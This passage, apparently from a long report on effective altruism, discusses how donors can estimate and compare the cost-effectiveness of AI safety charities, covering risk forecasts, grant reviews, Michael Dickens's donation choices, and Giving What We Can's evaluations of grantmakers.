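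*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives a less favourable estimate. It counts only people alive today and puts the cost of reducing existential risks generally at about $10,000 per year of life saved. A child saved by a bed net might gain 60 years, at roughly $90 per year. The timing of a catastrophe also matters. One 50 years away would threaten far fewer people alive today than one in 2030, because many will have died of other causes by then.

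### How much the guesses matter

Forecasters disagree widely about the first input, the chance that AI causes human extinction. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), by a student choosing a career, cites a tournament in which forecasters with strong records put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and specialists put it at 3 per cent. The post's calculator used 0.75 per cent, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group replied that its 2022 estimate was 25 per cent. The author, who had used an AI model to find sources, could not say where 0.75 per cent had come from. Changing the figure to 25 per cent would raise the post's estimate of the work's value about 33-fold.

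The share of the risk that research can remove is even harder to estimate. The calculator assumes that each doubling of total research effort cuts the risk by 5 per cent, a figure from a comment on an earlier forum post. The author says that nobody has measured it.

The chance of catastrophe and the tractability of the problem also depend on each other. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent probably thinks the problem is nearly hopeless, so their estimate should not use an optimist's figure for tractability. One way to allow for this is to assume that research shifts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. For a small shift, the risk removed is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1 or 99 per cent. Under this assumption, safety work looks most cost-effective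 to people who put the chance of catastrophe near 50 per cent.

Even co-authors can disagree by a large factor. Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, using two sets of inputs. With one set, which came largely from Denkenberger and a conference poll, the last dollar of a $30 million preparation programme would do 20 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety. With the inputs of his co-author Sandberg, the last dollar of a $50 million programme would do a twentieth as much good as a dollar for AI safety. Denkenberger works for a charity that promotes such preparations, which is another reason to look at both sets.

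In defence of such models, Sempere points out that multiplying several wide guesses often gives a narrower range than one might expect, because an overestimate of one input can offset an underestimate of another. If three independent guesses could each be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, their product would usually be within a factor of about 54 of the true value, not 1,000. This doesn't help if the errors have a common cause. For example, a modeller who is very worried about AI may overestimate both the danger and the value of the research.

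Another reply is that AI safety work looks cost-effective even on sceptical assumptions. The student's calculator values a new researcher's work as equivalent to donating about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities, but it counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion alive today would reduce the figure to roughly $450,000 a year, which is still more than nearly any graduate could donate.

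Finally, grantmakers who refuse to use numbers still have to guess which projects reduce risk most per dollar. If they don't write the guess down, nobody can correct it the way the Samotsvety member corrected the student's.

### Work that may make things worse

Most of these models assume that safety work helps, but Sempere is less sure. People from the same circles as the AI safety field helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thinks that warnings about powerful AI may have attracted investors who mainly wanted the power. A commenter on the student's post believed that much past safety research had sped up AI by making it easier to sell. The long dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is also about the risk that safety efforts do harm.

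The chance that a grant does harm affects an estimate more than an ordinary error does. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of averting 5 microdooms and a 40 per cent chance of adding 5. On average it averts one microdoom, at $125 per life saved. If the chance of harm is 45 per cent, the cost doubles to $250. At 50 per cent the grant does not reduce risk on average, and above that it increases risk. Modellers should therefore report risk reduced per dollar, which can be negative, because a cost per life saved is meaningless for a grant that does harm on average.

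The student suggested a 90 per cent chance that each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises it by 10 per cent. The expected benefit would then be a fifth lower than if the work were certain to help. Another commenter reported the default settings for a small AI project in a Rethink Priorities model, which were a 96.4 per cent chance of no effect and, if there was an effect, a 70 per cent chance that it was good. If good and bad effects are the same size, the bad ones cancel 43 per cent of the expected benefit from the good ones.

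Sempere offers donors several ways to respond. They can choose work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. They can accept some chance of harm and lower their estimates to account for it. Or they can argue that the world already knows AI is powerful, so further warnings will attract few new developers. The last argument is much stronger now than when Sempere wrote it, but it addresses only the worry about publicity. A safety technique that makes AI agents reliable enough to sell could still speed up development. A charity that takes this risk seriously should be able to explain which parts of its work could have that effect and why it expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

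### Tiny chances and enormous futures

With ranges this wide, the estimate can depend on which average one uses. Sempere's simulation of technical safety research has a median cost equivalent to about $33 a life. The mean cost across all the simulated cases is about $117,000 a life, because in some cases the research achieves almost nothing for its money. Averaging the risk reduced per dollar and then converting the result to a cost gives about $9 a life. The $9 figure is the right one for a donor who wants to maximise expected value, since it describes what a fixed donation achieves on average. But a minority of very optimistic cases pull the average risk reduction per dollar far above the median.

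Counting future people makes this much worse. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* shows that multiplying its median bar by a possible 1.4 × 10⁵² future lives gives about 3 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar. The paper argues against such reasoning, which its author once found convincing. An estimate that large would favour AI safety over nets even if it were a trillion trillion times too high, so no plausible evidence about a charity's work could change the comparison. Karnofsky's argument for discounting rough estimates is especially strong here.

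Defenders reply that the catastrophe may not be improbable, even though one donor's effect on it is tiny. Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes it worth $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. He concludes that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk could be justified. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that even low-probability catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety. These are good arguments for governments to take the problem seriously, but donors can't tell from them whether a particular charity can reduce the risk, and Jones says his conclusion depends on how effective the spending is.

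Sempere sets two cost limits to guard against being misled by small probabilities. He would eagerly fund a project that cost less than about $54,000 per microdoom, which is roughly what the cost would be if funders spent all their money and removed the whole risk. He would reject a project that cost more than about $30 million per microdoom, his rough estimate of the cost if tens of millions of people spent decades on the problem and solved it completely.

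His upper limit is equivalent to $3,750 per life saved, which is less than it costs to save a life with bed nets. But he is comparing ways to reduce existential risk, so a project can look better than nets on paper and still be a poor choice for someone who could fund a much better AI charity.

### What reviews of past grants have found

Reviewers can check whether grantees did what they had promised, although nobody can check afterward how many microdooms a grant averted.

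Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) graded 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. Not all of the grants were for AI work, and Sempere left out another five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. One of the two rounds, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) round, gave $875,150 to 21 grantees.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
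|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. They received 41 per cent of the money. Sempere couldn't judge six others, so the true share of grants could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. He found the results intuitively disappointing, but thought they might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better.

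The grades were rough because Sempere relied mostly on quick internet searches and did not contact most of the grantees. When he followed up with some who had left little trace online, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of the individual reviews private, partly because a wrong public verdict could badly hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

A project can also succeed without reducing risk. One of the best results came from a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos went from an average of about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. Sempere didn't know whether the viewers became researchers or donors, or whether the videos changed society in some other way.

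A review of 23 grants is also weak evidence about a fund that depends on rare successes. If one grant in 50 is good enough to justify the rest, a sample of 23 has only a 37 per cent chance of including one, and a reviewer would need about 150 grants for a 95 per cent chance. Sempere has since become more critical of the fund, citing his own unpublished research and how little time its managers spend on each grant. Readers can't check that research, so it deserves less weight than the grades.

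The 2019 round could also provide some evidence of what an extra donation achieves, which is harder to estimate than what the fund's donations achieve on average but more useful to a donor. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks. If the fund's records show which grants it would have made without that money, a reviewer could compare those grants with the additional ones.

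### Intermediate results that can be checked

Sempere recommends estimating intermediate results, such as useful research, policy work and mentoring. He warns against simply adding up scores on a checklist, because a charity with twice the points may not do twice the good. For a measure to be useful, the charity's work must change it, and that change must lead to a result closer to the goal of lower risk.

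| Measure | Does the charity's work change it? | Does the change matter? |
|---|---|---|
| People who enter AI safety research | Compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a training programme | Have experts rate their later work without knowing who was accepted |
| New ways to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models | Ask independent teams whether they would have developed the method anyway | Try the method on models with deliberately hidden faults, and see whether AI companies adopt it |
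| New laws | Record forecasts before the campaign and compare similar legislatures | Check whether companies behave differently afterwards |
| People who watch a video | Use viewing data from the platform | Show it to a random half of a group and survey everyone a year later |

FutureSearch's dated forecasts could help with the middle column, particularly for laws, although a campaign to pass one law is only a single case.

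Training programmes are the easiest place to start, because they accept many people and turn away others who are nearly as good. A hypothetical programme might spend $40,000 on each of 50 fellows who only just got in, or $2 million in total. If 30 of them work in AI safety three years later, compared with 20 of the 50 applicants who only just missed out, the programme added about ten researchers. Each additional researcher therefore cost about $200,000, rather than the $67,000 found by dividing the total by 30.

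With groups this small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39 percentage points. Combining four cohorts of the same size would narrow the range to roughly 10 to 30. Sempere suggests pooling cohorts this way and running randomised trials among applicants. A programme could run such a trial by choosing among its borderline candidates by lottery, and it would lose little by doing so because it can hardly tell them apart.

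Charities also need to avoid counting the same result several times. If one group trains a researcher, another employs her and a third pays for both, each may claim all of her work. Three claims of 10 microdooms then add up to 30, although her research averted only 10. Sempere suggests reducing each claim in proportion to the number of people the result required.

A donor could not learn from any of these studies how many microdooms a researcher averts, but may not need to know this to choose between similar charities. If one programme adds a researcher for $200,000 and another adds an equally good one for $400,000, the first is twice as cost-effective however many microdooms a researcher averts, as long as the research reduces the risk at all. The donor would still have to guess that number to compare either programme with mosquito nets.

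## How individual donors choose, and whether relying on experts is sound

Donors who want to support AI safety have no reliable estimate of what a gift would achieve, and usually little time to make one. They can give to a fund, follow someone's recommendations, enter a donor lottery or investigate charities themselves.

### What each method costs

Giving to a fund takes a few minutes. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that in 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million, or about $690 each, through a public fund that Longview has since closed to donations. These donors gave up control over where their money went and had to assume that the managers shared their values and judged projects better than the donors could. Donors who follow a published list make the final choice themselves, but the list may be months old, and other readers may already have given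 the top charity all it needs.

Investigating alone takes far more time. Suppose a reasonable look at the field takes 42 hours, and that the donor could instead work those hours at $50 an hour and donate the extra $2,100. For someone with $40,000 to donate, the research justifies the time if it makes each dollar about 5 per cent more effective. Someone with $1,000 could have given $3,100 instead, so the research would have to make each dollar more than three times as effective.

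A donor lottery avoids most of this work. Forty people might put in $1,000 each, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $40,000 goes. Each has a 1-in-40 chance of directing 40 times as much money, so nobody loses influence on average, and only the winner has to do the research. The case for a lottery depends on the winner doing that research properly and on $40,000 doing about as much good per dollar as $1,000. The second assumption is safe for all but the smallest charities. But 39 of the 40 donors will have no say that year, which some people would dislike even though the odds are fair.

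### Experiments on how people choose charities

Psychologists have studied how people choose between charities, but most of their subjects were members of the public, not effective altruists. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, asked how much more good the most effective charities for the global poor do than the average one. Members of the public said about 1.5 times as much, a sample of effective altruists said 50 times, and experts said 100 times. Participants who were told about the large difference gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one.

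Someone who thinks the best charity is only 1.5 times as good as the average has little reason to abandon a personal favourite. Effective altruists already believe that charities differ enormously, so not knowing this can't explain their mistakes. The experts' figure also applies only to global poverty, not to AI safety.

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tested letting people who don't want to give up their favourite charity split a gift between it and one that experts considered highly effective. This option raised donations to the effective charities by 76 per cent. Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice* offers the public the same kind of split, with up to 90 per cent in matching funds this December.

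The option to split a donation could reduce how much a committed effective altruist gives to effective charities. Someone who would have given an effective charity $100 may give it only $50 when offered a split. The option works well for the public because most people would otherwise give the full $100 to a favourite charity, so splitting moves $50 to an effective one.

### Michael Dickens's choice in 2024

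Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who used to earn to give, has explained his donations in unusual detail. He had previously funded research on how to set priorities, partly so that other people could think about causes for him. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024), he concluded that he had avoided existential risk as a cause for emotional reasons. He disliked the way people discussed human extinction while ignoring animals, but he thought the arguments for working on existential risk were stronger.

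He then chose policy over technical research. His median guess was that making advanced AI safe would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only about $1 billion. If he had been sure of both figures, a donation to research would have been almost worthless. Because he was unsure, he built a rough model with a wide range for each figure and estimated how often a donation might make the difference, much as a single vote matters only in a tied election.

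In Dickens's model, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic assumptions raised this to more than 1,000 times, while assuming nearly even odds that researchers would succeed without government help made research more cost-effective. Dickens admitted that he had chosen policy before building the model and would have tried changing the model first if its results had not supported that choice, so it is more useful as an explanation of his opinion than as evidence for it.

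He wanted an expert to choose the charities, but most grantmakers he found focused on technical research. He discovered Founders Pledge's recommendations on AI policy only after doing much of the work himself, and three of its seven choices were his three least favourite groups. He reviewed 28 organisations, spending one or two hours on each and stopping as soon as he found a reason not to donate.

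#### Avoiding the largest funder's grantees

As a rule of thumb, Dickens did not want to fund any group that Open Philanthropy had funded. He was 80 per cent confident that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy, because he thought it preferred groups that looked respectable and played down the danger of extinction, and would not support groups working against AI companies. He wanted to fund those groups, so he treated an Open Philanthropy grant as a warning about a group's strategy rather than a sign that it had too much money already.

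One reader called this bizarre, since a funder with poor judgement will still back some good organisations. Dickens replied that a grant was only weak to moderate evidence, and that he could ignore it once he had looked at what a group did. His final list supports this, since his top five included MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had funded years earlier, and Palisade Research, which it had recently recommended for a grant.

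| Rank | Group | Why he liked it | Planned gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Cheap tests of which messages about AI risk persuade people | $5,000 |
| 2 | PauseAI US | Protests, which few donors support, in the country with most of the major AI companies | $30,000 |
| 3 | Center for AI Policy | Direct lobbying of Congress, and a shortage of money | None |
| 4 | Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities for policymakers | None |
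| 5 | MIRI | Trusted leaders who had recently turned to advocacy | None |

He had given another $5,000 to PauseAI Global, a sister organisation of PauseAI US, before he finished writing. He accepted the usual argument that a small donor should give everything to the best charity, but his first choice was essentially a one-man organisation, and he didn't want to supply too much of its budget.

Dickens also had a better reason for choosing PauseAI US. Protests are especially unpopular with institutional funders, so an individual's donation makes more difference there. This would hold even if Open Philanthropy's judgement were excellent, as long as its reasons for avoiding protests had little to do with how well protests work.

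#### What two hours can miss

The short reviews contained mistakes. Dickens wrote that MIRI planned to address the public rather than policymakers, then corrected this after MIRI replied. He also described the Centre for the Governance of AI as mainly a technical research group, and readers told him this was wrong. He judged the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government and think tanks, partly on six pieces of its fellows' work that looked relevant to AI. He thought none was clearly useful and two were probably harmful. Six pieces is a small sample, and some policy groups do much of their work in private.

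One reader urged Dickens to send his notes to the organisations before publishing. Another, who had written similar reviews, said that a spreadsheet and a standard email made this manageable. Dickens had considered it but decided that the drawbacks, including the extra time, outweighed the benefits. Given the mistakes, he probably should have checked at least the factual claims with the organisations, although neither correction changed where he donated.

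He discusses his distrust of experts in *Thoughts on my donation process*. He was 99 per cent confident that large funders had private information about the popular groups he disliked, but about 75 per cent confident that seeing it wouldn't materially change his mind. He rated those groups slightly higher to allow for this information. He accepted that deferring to experts might give him the best chance of being right, but he thought the community needed more people to reason for themselves.

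If five people judge a project independently and each is right 65 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 76 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority will be right only 65 per cent of the time. But if five independent amateurs are each right 55 per cent of the time, their majority will be right only 59 per cent of the time, and they would do better to copy one expert who is right 65 per cent of the time. Independent thinking therefore helps the group most when the extra people are nearly as good as the experts, or when they publish reasoning that experts can correct, as Dickens did.

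Readers also challenged Dickens's strategy. He had listed several failed attempts to influence AI companies from the inside. One commenter replied that he should also count successes elsewhere, such as the opponents of slavery who ended it after gaining power in the American government. The commenter also worried that hostile campaigns would make the companies less willing to spend money on safety. Dickens said the first point had made him less certain, but he still thought pause protests were the least bad plan.

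He reached much the same conclusion a year later in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), where he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He had since reviewed research on protests and found it better than he expected, though the good studies covered nationwide protests, not small ones like PauseAI's. He still trusted no grantmaker enough to let it choose for him, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund came closest. One reader replied that his posts had inspired a large part of almost $30,000 in donations. Donors who follow Dickens are relying on reviews that took an hour or two each.

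### Choosing among the projects that others refused

A donor who looks for projects without a large funder risks adverse selection, because informed funders may already have rejected them. Suppose 30 of 100 projects are good and 70 are weak, and a large funder supports 24 of the good ones and 14 of the weak ones. Only 6 of the remaining 62 are good, so a donor who picks one at random has about a 10 per cent chance of choosing a good one, compared with 30 per cent among the original 100.

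A quick investigation helps, but not enough. If the donor approves 70 per cent of the good projects and 30 per cent of the weak ones, they end up with about 4 good projects and 17 weak ones, so four in five of their choices are still weak.

The calculation changes if the funder refuses projects for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose another 20 projects all organise protests, which the funder never supports, and 6 of them are good. A donor using the same quick investigation would approve about 4 good projects and 4 weak ones, so half of the donor's choices would be good. The donor is no more skilful than before, but has better projects to choose from because the funder has not already taken the best ones.

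Muehlhauser's account of Coefficient's refusals suggests that large funders do turn down good projects for such reasons. A foundation may also fear for its reputation, and busy staff can overlook a new group that needs less than $250,000. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work. A recommender in that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round estimated that groups in the affected categories faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. If the estimate is right, funders judged that the weakest project they funded in those categories did 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as the weakest they funded elsewhere.

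A group's legal form can help donors guess who else will fund it. American 501(c)(3) charities can receive tax-deductible gifts but may do only limited lobbying. Gifts to 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby freely, are not deductible, and Dickens could not give to them from his donor-advised fund. In the discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, its author defended the distinction as a useful shorthand for who else will donate. Dickens thought the difference between research and advocacy mattered more, since several advocacy groups, including PauseAI US, are 501(c)(3)s.

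Grassroots campaigns may still be short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls them very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded one such group, and most of the organisations in the article wrote their own descriptions, so the article is better evidence that these groups want money than that they would use it well.

Unpopular projects carry two other risks. The first is that a refusal may be a warning that the project could do harm. If ten donors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one funds it is

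1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

A donor who is the only person willing to fund a project should therefore find out why others refused, especially if the project could damage the whole field's reputation. The head of Dickens's first choice, the AI Safety and Governance Fund, told him that PauseAI US did more harm than good and that he should give elsewhere. Dickens knew about the incident behind much of the criticism and thought it less serious than the critic did. The critic's own group was also seeking donations, but he only advised Dickens against giving to PauseAI US and didn't ask for the money himself.

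The other risk is that a group will close because nobody else funds it. The Center for AI Policy, third on Dickens's list, wanted $1.6 million for 2025. His $30,000 would have covered less than 2 per cent of that, and the Center ran out of money that year. He gave the money to PauseAI US instead, which brought it to about five-sixths of its fundraising target, according to one of its supporters. Individuals who back projects that large funders avoid should generally look for ones that can survive on small gifts.

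### Evaluating the evaluators

Donors who prefer to rely on experts still have to decide which ones. Giving What We Can began studying evaluators and grantmakers in 2023 to help them choose. Its researchers look at how an organisation makes decisions and check some of its past work, but don't try to assess every charity it supports. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* says this work took an average of about 10 researcher-days per organisation, including planning and correspondence.

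The first round covered two funds for reducing catastrophic risk. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, had strong applicants, a good basic process and plenty of room for more funding, but it needed to record its reasons better and answer applicants faster. Giving What We Can blamed these problems mainly on a surge in applications and still recommended the fund, partly because it knew of no clearly better option.

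The other was Longview's fund, later named the Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, describes what the researchers saw:

- some private information on all of the fund's grants, with nearly full reasoning for several
- partial or full reasoning for six other Longview grants or investigations
- Longview's internal procedures and its list of expert advisers

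One grant was in a technical field that the researchers didn't know well. Longview had consulted two highly qualified independent advisers and made later payments depend on the first year's results. The researchers found no serious gap in the reasoning, but they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the important facts. For an older grant, they could compare Longview's forecasts with public information, and the grantee had done at least as well as predicted.

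The evaluation also found weaknesses. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Some investigations were much less thorough than others, and Longview had no fixed measure of a grant's benefit. The researchers saw only one case that Longview had considered carefully and then rejected, so they learned very little about whether it was turning good projects away. Donors worried about adverse selection need to know this most.

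Giving What We Can had a serious conflict of interest, which Townsend disclosed at the start. It had started the fund in 2022, chosen Longview to run it and written the fund's public grant reports. Those reports left out the arguments against grants that appeared in Longview's private documents. Giving What We Can took most of the blame for this and gave up managing the fund's communications during the evaluation.

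It could not justify ranking either fund above the other, and planned to split its own catastrophic risk money equally between them. The Long-Term Future Fund gave more to AI and to individuals or small new projects. Longview's fund preferred larger organisations and was more likely to replace money that another funder would have given.

Giving What We Can next evaluated Founders Pledge, but only its global health fund. *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* found errors and poorly justified guesses in some of the fund's cost-effectiveness calculations. The senior researcher who ran the fund had left, and there was too little internal review to reassure donors about its future quality. Giving What We Can did not recommend the fund, though it thought it might still be as good as GiveWell's. These findings are a reason to ask how Founders Pledge checks its other calculations, but they don't show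 that its AI work is poor.

| Fund or evaluator | Latest evaluation | Result | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2023 | Recommended | Closed |
| Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund | 2023 | Recommended | Closed |
| Founders Pledge, global health | 2024 | Not recommended | No newer evaluation |
| Founders Pledge, catastrophic risks | None by 2025 | No verdict | Still on offer |
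| GiveWell | 2025 | Recommended | Still recommended |

In its 2025 round, Giving What We Can evaluated only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, with about 20 researcher-days for each, according to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. It planned to return to the two catastrophic risk funds next, but both closed first. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that a new Transformative AI Fund has a similar purpose to the Long-Term Future Fund but a different team and scope, so the old evaluation doesn't apply. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators for 2026 but could not complete as many evaluations as it wanted.

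Its recommendations in this area are therefore changing. It still recommends GiveWell's top charities and funds, and its last review of animal charities favoured EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund and Animal Charity Evaluators' Movement Grants. But none of its evaluations from 2023 to 2025 covers a catastrophic risk fund that a donor can still give to. Founders Pledge still offers its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which aims to make disasters less likely and less damaging. A donor can reasonably choose this fund, but it has not had the independent check that the two closed funds had.

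### Advice for new mid-sized donors

The shortage of advice matters more now that staff of AI companies are becoming donors. In *Is EA prepared for an influx of new, medium-sized donors?*, Nathan Young (2025) imagined an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic who sells some shares and wants to give effectively. The employee disagrees with Coefficient Giving's methods, hasn't picked a charity and isn't rich enough to set up a foundation. Young wrote that such a donor could turn to Longview, the S-process or Manifund's system of letting trusted people make grants. He thought donors also needed a ranking of charities across causes, a page of fair criticisms and a simple tool to guide them to suitable advice.

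Commenters added Founders Pledge and the Effective Institutions Project, which advises large donors with interests in several causes. An employee of Senterra Funders, another adviser, said many such organisations could already present their services to Anthropic staff. Donors had lacked help in comparing causes, and some groups were beginning to work on that.

The proposed ranking was more controversial. One commenter thought a list covering every cause would be absurd when people in AI safety didn't want to compare charities within their own field, and suggested starting with separate lists. Another preferred fifteen competing rankings to one official ranking, because donors with different values need different answers. Young replied that nobody seemed to have tried, though he was building a ranking tool himself and looking for funding. Several rankings would be more useful than one if their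 authors worked independently and stated their assumptions.

Much of the best help is available only to donors who give above a minimum amount. Longview's AI safety advice and Lightcone Commons both start at about $100,000 a year, and joining the S-process as a funder takes at least $250,000 a round. Dickens asked whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund would add his money to the process, and it declined. People giving between about $20,000 and $100,000 can lose a lot by choosing badly, but they give too little to qualify for most private advisers.

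Giving circles could help them. Members research charities together and discuss where to give. AIM, which helps start new charities, runs some of these groups. If ten people divided 50 charities between them and spent two hours on each, every member would do 10 hours of research instead of 100. They would also have someone to challenge their conclusions. But a circle of colleagues from one AI company might share blind spots, particularly about charities that criticise their employer.

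Specialising can make sense for richer donors. *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* advised people giving $200,000 to $2 million a year to choose one area and spend one or two days a month looking for promising new projects. An average of one and a half days a month is 18 days a year, or about 144 hours. For someone who earns $300 an hour and gives $300,000 a year, that time is worth about $43,000, so the research is worthwhile if it makes the donations at least 14 per cent more effective.
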